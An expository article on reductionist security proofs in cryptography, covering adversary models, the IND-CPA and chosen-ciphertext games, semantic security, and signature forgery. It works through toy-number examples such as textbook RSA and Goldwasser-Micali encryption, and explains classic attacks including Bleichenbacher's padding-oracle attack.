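# Adversary models and reductionist security proofs in cryptography

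## What a cryptographic security proof claims

A cryptographic security proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem. The scheme might encrypt messages or sign documents. The problem is one that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Cryptographers have written such proofs since the early 1980s, and researchers now seldom propose a new scheme without one.

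Cryptographers call the attacker in such a proof the *adversary*. An adversary is any algorithm, whatever its strategy, that stays within stated limits on computation, information and access. The *adversary model* consists of those limits and the adversary's goal.

### The basic tools

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that only the intended recipient can turn back. In secret-key (or symmetric) encryption, the two parties use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so they must agree on it secretly beforehand. Public-key encryption removes that requirement. The recipient generates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Reyzin points out in *Encryption* that the sender still has to know that the public key is genuine, because an interceptor who substitutes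 a different key can read everything. Symmetric encryption is much faster, so most systems use public-key encryption only to deliver a symmetric key, then use that key to encrypt the bulk of the data.

Other tools guard against forgery. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret key. The recipient recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. A digital signature does a similar job with a key pair. The signer uses the private key, and anyone can check the result with the public one. A signature can therefore convince a third party, unlike a MAC, which either holder of the shared key could have made. Many of these schemes rely on a hash function, which compresses an input of any length to a short string (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). Nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same output.

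Public-key methods need an operation that is easy to do and hard to undo. In RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, the public key consists of an exponent e and a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. The sender encrypts a message m by computing the remainder of m^e on division by N. The *RSA problem* is to recover m from that remainder and the public key, without knowing the primes. In the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, Alice and Bob start with a public prime p and a public number g. Alice picks a secret number a and sends Bob the remainder of g^a on division by p, and Bob does the same with a secret number b. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and takes the remainder on division by p, so both get the remainder of g^(ab). The *Diffie-Hellman problem* is to compute this shared value from p, g and the two transmitted numbers,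 without knowing a or b.

### Perfect secrecy and its price

The strongest kind of secrecy holds no matter how much computing power the eavesdropper has. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon assumed an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. He defined a system as having *perfect secrecy* if seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible message.

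The one-time pad, which the engineer Gilbert Vernam patented in 1919, meets this definition. It combines the message with a random key of the same length, bit by bit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. Suppose the message is 1011 and four coin tosses give the key 0110. The ciphertext is 1101, and the recipient gets the message back by combining 1101 with the key again. An eavesdropper who tries all sixteen keys on 1101 will get each of the sixteen four-bit messages once. For example, the key 1101 yields 0000 and the key 0010 yields 1111. Every key was equally likely, so the ciphertext gives the eavesdropper no reason to prefer one message to another, however fast their computer is.

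The pad is secure only if the key is used once. If the sender encrypts a second message, 1001, under the same key, the ciphertext is 1111. The eavesdropper can then compare 1101 with 1111 and learn that the two messages differ only in the third bit.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy always requires this much key. Reyzin gives the argument in *Information-Theoretic Encryption*, lecture notes from Boston University. If no key decrypts a ciphertext to a certain message, an enemy who sees that ciphertext can rule the message out, and the secrecy isn't perfect. So every message needs a key that decrypts the ciphertext to it, and since each key decrypts the ciphertext to only one message, there must be at least as many keys as messages. To send a gigabyte with perfect secrecy, two people need a gigabyte of fresh random key, which they must deliver in advance by some equally safe route.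 Shannon thought this worthwhile for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where there are only a few possible messages, such as "yes" and "no".

### Adversaries of limited power

Nearly all cryptography in daily use aims to resist only adversaries with limited computing power. A 128-bit key can encrypt gigabytes, but an adversary who tried all 2^128 keys would recognise the one that produces sensible text. The scheme is safe only if the adversary can't do that much work and knows no shortcut.

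A large number of keys doesn't rule out a shortcut. The simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26. A machine that tested a million keys a second would need about 6 × 10^12 years, on average, to find the right one. (Shannon calculated 3 × 10^12 because he took 26! to be half its true size.) Yet people solve these ciphers for fun by counting letters and guessing that the most common symbol stands for E, which eliminates an enormous number of keys at once. Shannon calculated that 88 tests would be enough if each one halved the number of remaining keys.

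Modern definitions therefore limit the adversary's total work but not its method. Each scheme has a *security parameter*, n, which sets how hard the scheme should be to break and is often the key length in bits. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. For a 128-bit key, n³ is about 2.1 million, while the number of possible keys, 2^n, is about 3.4 × 10^38. Doubling n to 256 multiplies n³ by 8 and 2^n by about 3.4 × 10^38. The usual security proof covers all polynomial-time adversaries, including those that make random choices, but no slower ones.

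Such an adversary could always guess the key correctly by luck, so the definitions allow a *negligible* chance of success, meaning a probability that shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial as n grows. The chance of guessing an n-bit key in one try is 1/2^n, which is negligible; at n = 128 it is about 3 × 10^-39. A probability of 1/n^10 is not negligible, even though it is less than 10^-21 at n = 128, because an adversary could repeat the attack n^10 times, which is still a polynomial number, and expect to succeed about once. Polynomial time and negligible probability both describe what happens as n grows. They don't guarantee security at any particular key length, so a user who wants that guarantee needs an explicit numerical bound.

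### From patching to defining

Until the 1980s cryptographers mostly worked by trial and error. Someone designed a cipher that withstood the known attacks, someone else found a new attack, and designers patched the weakness or started again. After analysts broke simple substitution by counting letters, designers turned to the Vigenère cipher, which changes its substitution from one letter to the next according to a keyword. Analysts then noticed that the keyword repeats, and broke the cipher by counting the letters at each keyword position separately. Shannon described this pattern of design and attack as the weakness of many systems. Reyzin calls it "design-then-break" and quotes Edgar Allan Poe, an amateur cryptographer, as saying that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve." This method can show that a cipher is weak but not that it is strong, because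 a cipher that has withstood every attack so far may still be broken by a new one.

Every modern proof still uses one rule from this earlier period. In an 1883 study of military cryptography, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a system stay secure even if the enemy captures it, so that only the key has to remain secret. Shannon adopted the same rule, calling it pessimistic and therefore safe, and in the long run realistic, since designers must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the adversary in a proof starts out knowing everything except the keys and the random choices of the honest parties.

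Shannon also saw a possible way out of the cycle, which was to design a cipher so that breaking it required solving a problem already known to be laborious, such as a large system of complicated equations. But he found the relevant ideas too hard to define precisely, and offered general principles instead of the theorems he would have liked.

Goldwasser and Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, supplied the missing definition in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982). They started from a weakness in existing public-key schemes such as RSA. Even when it is hard to recover a whole message from its ciphertext, it may be easy to recover part of it, or to recover the whole message if it has a special form, as English sentences do. They compared such encryption to covering one's face with a handkerchief, which doesn't stop close friends from recognising the person or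 strangers from seeing height and hair colour. Their test case was a card game played over the telephone, which is spoiled if an opponent learns even the colour of a card.

Goldwasser and Micali first defined what encryption ought to achieve. The journal version of their paper, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), requires that anything an efficient algorithm can work out about the message from the ciphertext, it could also have worked out without the ciphertext. Suppose 70 percent of a general's messages are orders to wait. Anyone who always guesses "wait" will be right 70 percent of the time. The ciphertext must not raise that figure by more than a negligible amount, and the same must hold for every other fact about the message except its length. Goldwasser and Micali described this as Shannon's perfect secrecy adapted to polynomially bounded adversaries. They also gave an equivalent definition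 as a guessing game between two messages, which most proofs now use. They then presented a scheme that encrypts each bit with fresh randomness, and proved that any adversary that could learn something from its ciphertexts would yield an efficient algorithm for a problem in number theory that had been open since Gauss.

It was new to define security before trying to prove it, though the order seems obvious. The cryptographer Mihir Bellare remarks in *Proofs Probable*, a Communications of the ACM profile of Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, that in 2,000 years people had never seriously asked what it means to break a cryptographic system.

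### The parts of the argument

Koblitz and Menezes's *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) divides a security proof into four components: a protocol description, definitions, assumptions and the proof itself. Both mathematicians have long criticized how the field uses such proofs, which they would rather call "arguments", but this division is neutral. The protocol might be a MAC in which the tag on a message m is F(k, m), where F is a publicly known function with 128-bit outputs and k is the secret key.

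The protocol description covers every step, including how the parties choose their keys and what they check. Here, the parties pick k at random, the sender attaches F(k, m) to m, and the recipient recomputes the tag and compares it with the one received. A check is easy to leave out of a more elaborate protocol. Koblitz and Menezes cite an anonymous authentication scheme that became an international standard although its description omitted a test for one degenerate value. Without that test, anyone could produce valid signatures on behalf of a trusted security chip.

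A security definition specifies the adversary's goal, how it may interact with the protocol, and how much it can compute. The usual definition for a MAC lets a polynomial-time adversary request tags on any messages it chooses. The adversary wins if it then produces a valid tag on a message whose tag it never requested.

The designer must next state the assumptions, which nobody has proved. For this MAC, the assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish F, under a secret random key, from a truly random function.

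The proof shows that if the assumption holds, the scheme meets the definition. If the tags came from a truly random function, an adversary could only guess the tag on a new message, with one chance in 2^128 of being right. An adversary that forges tags noticeably more often than that could be used to tell F from a random function, which the assumption rules out. Cryptographers call this kind of argument a *reduction* because it reduces the hard problem to breaking the scheme, by giving an algorithm that solves the problem using a successful adversary as a subroutine.

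Koblitz and Menezes add a fifth step, interpretation, which means telling the scheme's users exactly what the theorem guarantees. For the MAC, the theorem guarantees protection against forgery by an adversary that sees messages and tags. The definition does not cover an attacker who also measures how long the recipient takes to reject a wrong tag, and Koblitz and Menezes note that such timing attacks on MACs are practical.

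Theorems of this type share one form:

> If an adversary of this class wins this game against the scheme with more than negligible advantage, then an efficient algorithm solves this problem.

The game is the definition written as a contest with a rule for winning, and the *advantage* is how far the adversary's chance of winning exceeds the chance of winning by guessing. Users of the scheme rely on the contrapositive of the statement, which is that if the problem is hard, no adversary in this class does much better than guessing. Because the class includes every algorithm within the limits, the theorem also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which the old method of testing a cipher against known attacks could not do. The theorem doesn't cover attackers outside the class, or attackers pursuing a goal that the game doesn't count as winning.

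The word "if" can't be dropped from security claims about schemes with short reusable keys or public keys, although the one-time pad needs no unproven assumption. In public-key encryption, as Reyzin notes, the ciphertext and the public key together determine the message completely. The scheme is secure only because extracting the message takes too long. Proving that without an assumption would require proving that no fast method of extraction exists. This would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer were yes, polynomial-time attacks would exist on all such schemes.

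Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* warns that nobody can prove that breaking any known practical cryptosystem takes some very large number of operations, even with the best algorithm. Goldwasser and Micali gave the same reason in 1984 for basing their scheme on an assumption. The opening lecture of MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), a course that Goldwasser co-teaches, still lists the existence of functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert as an assumption. The lecture also presents basing a scheme on a hard problem as a choice that can't lose, since either the scheme is secure or someone has solved the problem, and quotes Micali: "Either way, science wins." The second outcome could still harm those who rely on the scheme, such as banks.

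## The security game: what counts as breaking encryption

A theorem of this form needs a rule for when the adversary has won, and for encryption the obvious rules don't work. If the adversary had to find the key, a scheme that sent every message unencrypted would count as secure, since its ciphertexts reveal nothing about the key. If it had to recover the whole message, a scheme could leak half of every message and still count as secure. Bellare and Rogaway, in *Symmetric Encryption*, describe an investor who sends a broker one bit for each stock on an agreed list, 1 for "buy" and 0 for "sell". An eavesdropper who learns only the first bit knows what the investor is doing with the first stock, and one who learns only the sum of the bits knows how many stocks the investor is buying. But security can't require the eavesdropper to have no idea what the message is, because they may already know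 that it is an English word or begins with a standard header.

### The game, move by move

Cryptographers settled on a guessing game that covers all these leaks at once. They call it IND-CPA, for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. It runs as follows:

1. The challenger generates a key and keeps it secret. In public-key encryption it generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key.
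2. The adversary requests encryptions of any messages it likes, one at a time, and sees each ciphertext before choosing the next message.
3. The adversary submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger tosses a coin to choose a hidden bit b, encrypts m_b and returns the ciphertext.
5. The adversary may request more encryptions, including encryptions of m₀ and m₁. It then guesses b, and wins if the guess is right.

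An adversary that guesses at random wins half the time, so its advantage is the distance between its chance of winning and 1/2. An adversary that wins three times in four has an advantage of 1/4, and so does one that loses three times in four, since reversing its answers would make it win that often. A scheme is IND-CPA secure if every polynomial-time adversary has a negligible advantage. Bellare and Rogaway double the advantage so that it runs from 0 to 1, and they let the adversary submit many pairs, all answered with the same hidden bit.

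The two messages must have equal length because longer messages generally produce longer ciphertexts. An adversary that could submit the word "yes" and the text of a novel would beat almost any scheme by looking at the length of the ciphertext. To prevent that, a scheme would have to pad every message to the length of the longest one it allows.

There are two reasons to let the adversary choose the messages. First, real attackers can often do so. The slides for the American University of Beirut's *Applied Cryptography* course point out that attackers can trick systems into encrypting data they supply, and anyone can encrypt with a public key. Second, designers don't know what people will send. Bellare and Rogaway hold that encryption should protect data in any format, so that users never have to think about it. If no efficient adversary can find a pair of messages whose encryptions it can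 tell apart, the scheme protects whichever pair matters to a particular user.

### Why textbook RSA loses

An adversary can win this game every time against RSA in its plain form, called textbook RSA. With the toy public key N = 55 and e = 3, the adversary can submit the messages 2 and 3. It then uses the public key to compute their encryptions, 2³ = 8 and 3³ = 27. If the challenger returns 8, the message was 2, and if it returns 27, the message was 3. The adversary's advantage is 1/2, the largest possible.

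A bigger N doesn't help, because even with a 2048-bit N the adversary can encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext. This doesn't require factoring N or solving the RSA problem, so the scheme fails even if that problem is hard. Sloan (1986) notes in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* that the attack is also realistic whenever there are few possible messages. An eavesdropper who knows that the message is a single digit can encrypt all ten digits and look for a match. With the toy key, the ciphertext 13 must be an encryption of 7, because 7³ = 343 leaves a remainder of 13 on division by 55.

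Textbook RSA fails because it is deterministic, which means the same message always gives the same ciphertext. Deterministic secret-key schemes fail too. The adversary requests an encryption of X, then submits X and Y as its pair. If the challenger's reply matches the first ciphertext, the hidden message is X. *Security Against Chosen Plaintext Attacks* (Rosulek, 2021) compares encryption to sealed envelopes, where nobody should be able to tell whether two envelopes contain the same text.

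Encrypting a message twice must therefore give different results. Secret-key schemes can achieve this with fresh random numbers, a counter, or a *nonce*, a number that the caller supplies and never repeats. Public-key encryption must use random numbers, because the adversary can reproduce any encryption whose inputs it knows or can guess.

A changing input isn't always enough, even in secret-key encryption. Cipher-block chaining, a common way to encrypt long messages, combines the first block of the message with a starting value, bit by bit as in the one-time pad, and then applies a keyed scrambling function called a block cipher. Bellare and Rogaway show that this is insecure if the starting value is a counter. While the counter is at 0, the adversary requests an encryption of the block 0, so the block cipher scrambles 0. The counter moves to 1, and the adversary submits the blocks 0 and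 1 as its pair. If the challenger picks 1, combining it with the counter gives 0 again, and the adversary sees the same scrambled block as before. If the challenger picks 0, the scrambled block is different. The adversary wins every time because it can predict the counter, so a random starting value prevents the attack.

### Hiding a single bit

Adding randomness to an existing public-key scheme does not always repair it. Suppose that, to send one bit, the sender picks a large random number whose last bit is the message, then applies a function that is hard to invert. Goldwasser and Micali showed that this isn't safe in general, because the function can still reveal the last bit. An example is the function that turns x into the remainder of g^x on division by a large prime p, for a suitable g. Nobody knows a fast way to recover x in general, but its last bit is easy to find. That bit is 0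 exactly when the result is the remainder of some square number, and there is a fast test for that when p is prime.

The same test has no known fast version when the modulus is a product of two large unknown primes, and Goldwasser and Micali based their scheme on this difference. A number is a *quadratic residue* modulo N if it is the remainder when some square is divided by N. The recipient publishes N, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a quadratic residue. For each bit, the sender picks a random x that shares no factor with N. The sender encrypts 0 as the remainder of x² modulo N, which is a quadratic residue, and 1 as the remainder of y·x², which is not.

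With N = 55 and y = 2, a sender who picks x = 7 encrypts 0 as 49 and 1 as 43, the remainder when 98 is divided by 55. Across all choices of x, each bit has ten possible ciphertexts. The recipient knows that 55 is 5 × 11 and only needs to divide the ciphertext by 5. A square number that isn't a multiple of 5 always leaves a remainder of 1 or 4, so 49, which leaves 4, decrypts to 0, and 43, which leaves 3, decrypts to 1. The recipient has to choose a y that is a non-residue modulo both primes. Otherwise an eavesdropper could read the bit by calculating the Jacobi symbol, which doesn't require the factors of N.

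The attack on textbook RSA fails here. The adversary can encrypt 0 and 1 repeatedly, but for an N of realistic size its ciphertexts will almost never match the challenger's. To win, it has to tell residues from non-residues without knowing the factors of N, which is the old number-theory problem that Goldwasser and Micali's proof relies on. Their encryption scheme was the first proved to meet such a definition.

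It also produces very long ciphertexts. With a 2048-bit N, every bit of the message becomes a 2048-bit number, so one kilobyte of text becomes two megabytes. In *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information*, Blum and Goldwasser later avoided most of this expansion with a randomised scheme that they say compares favourably with RSA in speed and ciphertext size.

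### Semantic security

Users of encryption care more about *semantic security*, the property Goldwasser and Micali started from, than about guessing games between two messages. It means that the ciphertext adds nothing to what an efficient algorithm could work out without it. Reyzin defines it by comparing two algorithms, A and B, that both try to guess some fact about the message, such as whether a general is ordering the army to wait. A receives the ciphertext, the public key, the length of the message and any background information about it. B receives only the length and the background information. The scheme is semantically secure if every efficient A has an efficient B that does as well, up to a negligible difference, for any fact and any probability distribution of messages.

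A scheme is semantically secure exactly when no efficient adversary wins the guessing game. One direction has a short proof. If an efficient adversary can tell the encryptions of two messages apart, it can attack a sender who chooses between those two with equal probability. It can guess from the ciphertext which message was sent and be right more than half the time, which nobody could do without the ciphertext. The scheme therefore isn't semantically secure.

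Dodis and Ruhl (1999) found a simple argument for the other half in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*. Suppose again that 70 percent of the general's orders are to wait. Suppose also that all the messages have the same length, and that some algorithm A can tell from the ciphertext, with 80 percent accuracy, whether the order is to wait. An adversary can use A to win the guessing game. It draws two messages at random from the general's usual mix, submits them as its pair and runs A on the ciphertext it gets back. If A's output is true of only one of the two messages, the adversary guesses that one. Otherwise it guesses at random.

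A's answer is true of the encrypted message with probability 0.8. It is true of the other message with probability at most 0.7, because the ciphertext contains no information about that message and blind guessing can't do better. The adversary therefore wins with probability at least 1/2 + (0.8 − 0.7)/2 = 0.55, and its advantage over 1/2 is far from negligible.

This adversary has to check whether A's answer is true of each message. Dodis and Ruhl therefore limit the definition to facts that an efficient algorithm can check, and argue that a guess nobody can verify is of little use to an attacker. Goldwasser and Micali covered every fact, including those no computer could calculate, but their proof is longer and loses more of the attacker's advantage. Dodis and Ruhl's proof halves that advantage, while the original, by their account, squares it.

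### Three definitions that agree

Andrew Yao proposed a third definition in 1982, based on compression. Alice wants to send Bob a batch of messages in as few bits as possible. Bob has their ciphertexts but not the key. The encryption is secure in Yao's sense if Alice needs to send as many bits as she would if Bob didn't have the ciphertexts.

Sloan explains how a leak would help Alice send a batch of messages to Bob. Suppose each message is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the batch is 1001. If Bob doesn't have the ciphertexts, Alice must send four bits. If he does, and some algorithm can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 slightly better than chance, she can send just three bits, 101, which show whether each message differs from the next. Bob then knows that the batch is either 1001 or 0110. He runs the algorithm on each ciphertext and picks the candidate that agrees with most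 of its answers. In a long batch the majority is almost certain to be right, so Alice saves one bit.

Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, proved that Yao's compression-based definition, semantic security and the guessing game are equivalent. They took this as evidence that the field had found the right way to formalise security. It is good evidence because the three definitions look so different. If the guessing game had depended on an arbitrary detail of its rules, Yao's definition would probably have classified some cryptosystems differently.

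Sloan reports that the three definitions, two of which came from Goldwasser and Micali, were not equivalent as first published. Goldwasser and Micali's versions allowed a scheme to adapt to the probabilities of the messages it would carry. Sloan describes a scheme that, when all messages of a given length are equally likely, encrypts every message properly except the all-zeros and all-ones messages, which it sends in the clear. Those two come up so rarely that the scheme satisfies the definitions based on averages. It fails the guessing game, because the adversary can submit those two messages. Sloan removed the discrepancy by requiring a scheme to work for all message probabilities without knowing them. He calls such changes minor, and this one at least is easy to defend, since it brings the laxer definitions up to the standard of the strictest.

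All three definitions also assume an adversary that only listens. Their agreement can't show that this is the right adversary to assume. Security against an adversary that can get other ciphertexts decrypted requires a stronger definition.

### The same format for signatures

Signature schemes had a similar problem. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people called schemes "secure" without specifying the attack, so it was no surprise when an unforeseen attack broke them. Their definition leads to a game like the one for MACs, except that the adversary also has the public key. The adversary requests signatures on messages of its choice, and each request may depend on earlier replies. To win, it must then produce a valid signature on a new message, because otherwise it could just repeat a signature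 it had received.

A notary public signs more or less any document that people bring, so it is realistic to let the adversary request signatures on documents it chooses. The adversary has no hidden bit to guess in this game, so its advantage is its chance of producing a forgery. Shoup (2004) describes a common format for such games, in which a probability must stay very close to a target, which is 1/2 for the guessing game and 0 for forgery.

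Textbook RSA loses this game as well. With N = 55 and e = 3, a valid signature on m is a number whose cube leaves remainder m when divided by 55. The adversary requests signatures on 2 and 3 and receives 18 and 42. It multiplies them to get 756, which leaves remainder 41. The cube of 41 leaves remainder 6, so 41 is a valid signature on 6, a message the signer never signed.

The adversary can also forge a signature without making any requests. It picks a signature first, say 4, and cubes it to get 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by the modulus. So 4 is a valid signature on 9. Goldwasser and colleagues call this an existential forgery, since the adversary has no control over the message, and concede that it may be only a minor nuisance. It still counts as a win because a designer can't know which numbers will be meaningful, and a random-looking string might be a key.

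Whether a scheme is secure can depend on what requests the adversary is allowed to make. In a scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, a signature on m is a square root of m modulo N. Forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring N if the adversary sees only signatures on messages it didn't choose. An adversary that can choose the messages picks a random x and requests a signature on x². With N = 55 and x = 4, it requests a signature on 16. But 16 has four square roots modulo 55, and the signer doesn't know which one the adversary started from. Suppose the signer returns 26, whose square, 676, leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55. The difference between 26 and 4 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 55, so the adversary has factored N and can now sign any message. The attack succeeds on about half of attempts.

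### What the encryption game leaves out

Because of the equal-length rule, an IND-CPA-secure scheme may reveal the length of a message. If the investor sent the words "buy" and "sell" instead of single bits, a scheme that preserved length would reveal every order. The users would have to pad the words to the same length themselves.

The game also doesn't test whether encryption hides the fact that two people are communicating. An eavesdropper on a real network can see who is writing to whom, when and how often. If two rival companies' lawyers suddenly start exchanging hundreds of encrypted messages a day, an observer who can't decrypt any of them may still guess that a merger is coming.

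A less obvious gap is that the game doesn't cover messages containing the private key. The adversary has to work out its two messages from what it can see, so it can't submit that key. But a user might well encrypt it, for example when backing up a whole disk, and Sloan points out that Goldwasser and Micali's proof no longer holds in that case.

A scheme can also meet the game's definition of security even if it lets someone alter a message without reading it. In the Goldwasser-Micali scheme with N = 55 and y = 2, an interceptor who sees the ciphertext 49 can double it modulo 55 and pass on the result, 43. The recipient then decrypts the opposite of the bit that was sent, even though the interceptor doesn't know what that bit was.

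## The powers granted to the adversary

The interceptor who turns 49 into 43 sends the recipient an altered ciphertext, which is not a move in the IND-CPA game. If the recipient acts on the altered message, or complains that it makes no sense, the interceptor may learn something about the original. A designer has to decide which powers of this kind the adversary gets before proving anything.

### Limits on ability, not on strategy

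Most of the field follows a rule that *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) states in its strict form. Designers should assume nothing about the adversary's strategy, because they can justify assumptions only about its computational abilities. Goldreich argues that the adversary attacks after the designer has finished, that it deliberately pushes the system into unusual states, and that the damage almost always comes from behaviour the designer didn't expect. A defence built around expected attacks is therefore weakest against the attacks most likely to do damage.

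Goldreich wrote the essay to attack Koblitz and Menezes, whom he accuses of preferring intuition to rigorous analysis. Koblitz and Menezes reply in effect that formal models have a history of falling far short of what real attackers can do. They can both be right, because Goldreich's rule leaves only the adversary's strategy open. Every security game still limits what the adversary can see and whom it can query, and real attackers may not be bound by those limits.

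### Access to decryption

The best-known extra power is a decryption *oracle*, a service that the adversary may query without seeing how it works. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, distinguish two versions of this chosen-ciphertext attack. In the non-adaptive version, CCA1, the adversary may have any ciphertext decrypted, but only until it receives the challenge ciphertext. People call this a lunchtime attack because it resembles using a colleague's computer during the lunch break. In the adaptive version, CCA2, the service continues after the challenge, and the adversary may submit anything except the challenge ciphertext itself. Both games are otherwise the same as IND-CPA. "IND-CCA" without a number now usually means the adaptive version, as Bellare and colleagues recommended.

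An adversary can always win the CCA2 game against Goldwasser-Micali encryption. If the challenge ciphertext is 49, the adversary may not request its decryption, but it can double the ciphertext as the interceptor did, which flips the encrypted bit, and request the decryption of the result, 43. The oracle returns 1, so the original bit was 0. This attack fails in the CCA1 game because the adversary loses access to the oracle before it receives the challenge ciphertext.

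CCA2 security also prevents an adversary from turning a ciphertext into another one whose message is related to the original message. Dolev, Dwork and Naor called encryption with this property *non-malleable*. In a sealed-bid auction without it, a rival who could turn an encrypted bid into an encryption of that bid plus one would outbid it without learning the amount. Bellare and colleagues proved that CCA2 security guarantees non-malleability, even against an adversary with the same decryption oracle, and that CCA1 security doesn't guarantee non-malleability.

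Bellare and colleagues concede that a service that decrypts everything except the one message the adversary cares about is artificial if taken literally. They defend it by arguing that something very like it arises when protocols use encryption to agree on session keys, and that a scheme that meets the stronger definition is harder to misuse.

Even the ban on decrypting the challenge ciphertext was ambiguous. Koblitz and Menezes report that in 2009 Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz noticed several discrepancies in the supposedly settled definition of IND-CCA security. Some authors applied the ban only after the adversary had received the challenge, while others applied it from the start, which matters if the adversary happens to submit the same ciphertext earlier. Some counted a violation as a loss, and others considered only adversaries that never commit one. For public-key encryption these versions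 aren't all equivalent, so two proofs of IND-CCA security may establish different properties.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that ordinary web servers were acting as decryption oracles, though they revealed only one fact per query. In SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic, a browser chose a secret, padded it in a format called PKCS #1 and encrypted it with the server's RSA key. Every padded message began with the bytes 0 and 2. If a server decrypted a ciphertext and found the format wrong, it could return an error message, so anyone could submit a ciphertext and learn whether its decryption had the right format.

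That was enough because RSA ciphertexts are easy to alter. If c is the encryption of m, then c·s^e is the encryption of m·s, for any number s. For example, suppose N = 9991 = 97 × 103 and every properly padded message lies between 2000 and 2999. The attacker has recorded an encryption of m and knows only that m is one of these thousand numbers. They submit altered ciphertexts for s = 2, 3, 4 and so on. The server rejects the first twelve and accepts the one for s = 14, so 14m must leave a remainder between 2000 and 2999 when divided by 9991. Only 74 of the thousand candidates satisfy this, those from 2284 to 2355 together with 2998 and 2999. Further acceptances narrow the list until only m = 2345 remains.

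Against a 1024-bit RSA key, Bleichenbacher's attack needed on the order of a million queries. It didn't find the server's private key, but it recovered the secret of a recorded session, and with it the traffic. Bellare and colleagues, writing within months, pointed out that the padded scheme didn't even meet CCA1, and took the attack as a warning against assuming any security beyond IND-CPA that nobody has demonstrated. (Later attackers got the same yes-or-no answer from response times.)

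The encryption oracle can also be too weak. In the usual game, the adversary submits whole messages, but Joux, Martinet and Valette observed that a smart card may encrypt one block at a time and return each result immediately. In cipher-block chaining, the previous ciphertext block serves as the starting value for the next block. An adversary who has already seen it can choose the next block so that the cipher's input repeats, just as it can when the starting value is a predictable counter. Koblitz and Menezes also describe the BEAST attack, which Duong and Rizzo presented in 2011 against TLS 1.0, the successor to SSL. TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of one message as the starting value of the next, so an attacker could see the value in advance.

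### Computing power

Shannon assumed an adversary with unlimited computing power, while most later proofs assume one limited to polynomial time. A concrete definition sets numerical limits instead. In an example from Koblitz and Menezes, the adversary has time t and q queries, and must identify with probability at least 1/2 + ε which of two messages a ciphertext contains.

Separate limits on the running time t and the number of queries q make sense because the adversary can compute on its own machines, but each query needs an answer from someone who holds the key. Users can cap q by changing keys after a set number of messages, but they can't cap t, so they need a key long enough for any plausible value of t. An adversary that tries 2^80 keys has only a 2^-48 chance (about 4 × 10^-15) of finding a random 128-bit key.

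A quantum adversary also runs in polynomial time, but on a quantum computer. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could efficiently factor numbers and solve the Diffie-Hellman problem, which would break RSA, Diffie-Hellman key exchange and Goldwasser-Micali encryption. Secret-key schemes would be weakened less, because Grover's quantum search would still take about 2^64 steps to find a 128-bit key, and doubling the key length restores the original security level. An adversary can record ciphertexts now and decrypt them once such a computer exists, so anyone whose secrets have to last for decades should already plan for quantum adversaries.

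### How participants may behave

In many protocols the adversary is one of the participants. Suppose several hospitals want to compute joint statistics without showing each other their records. A *passive* adversary follows the protocol but tries to work out the other hospitals' records from the messages it receives. A *malicious* adversary may do anything, including sending false messages or stopping halfway. Under Goldreich's rule, a protocol should be secure against a malicious adversary, but this usually takes much more computation.

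Aumann and Lindell proposed a compromise in 2007. Their *covert* adversary is willing to cheat in any way, but only if the others are unlikely to catch it. Suppose one hospital prepares ten scrambled copies of a program, and another opens nine at random to check them before running the tenth. If one copy has been doctored, it escapes inspection with probability 1/10. That is too high for security against a malicious adversary, whose chance of success must be negligible, but the risk of being caught may deter a hospital with a reputation to lose.

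A *rational* adversary follows its own interests, which the designer has to specify. Halpern and Teague studied people who each hold a share of a secret and can reconstruct it only by pooling their shares. If everyone wants the secret but would rather the others didn't get it, nobody gains by sending their share. A protocol with a known last round doesn't help, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Teague instead proposed a protocol of random length, in which anyone who cheats risks ending the exchange before the secret is reconstructed.

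Both models reintroduce assumptions about the adversary's strategy in exchange for more efficient or more natural protocols. A proof of security against covert adversaries gives no guarantee against someone who doesn't mind getting caught, such as an intruder using a hospital's stolen credentials.

### Many users, many protocols

Classic security definitions for encryption and signatures assume a single user. Koblitz and Menezes object that a real adversary can attack n users at once, often with about n times the chance of breaking into at least one account for roughly the same effort, which can badly weaken a proof's numerical guarantee.

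Adding users also makes new kinds of attack possible. Halevi and Krawczyk proved a password protocol secure for one user, provided its encryption scheme met a certain weak requirement. Their proof considered only adversaries that pose as that user, Alice. Boyarsky then designed an encryption scheme that met the requirement but let an adversary learn Alice's password by watching her log in and then interacting with the server as a second user, Bob.

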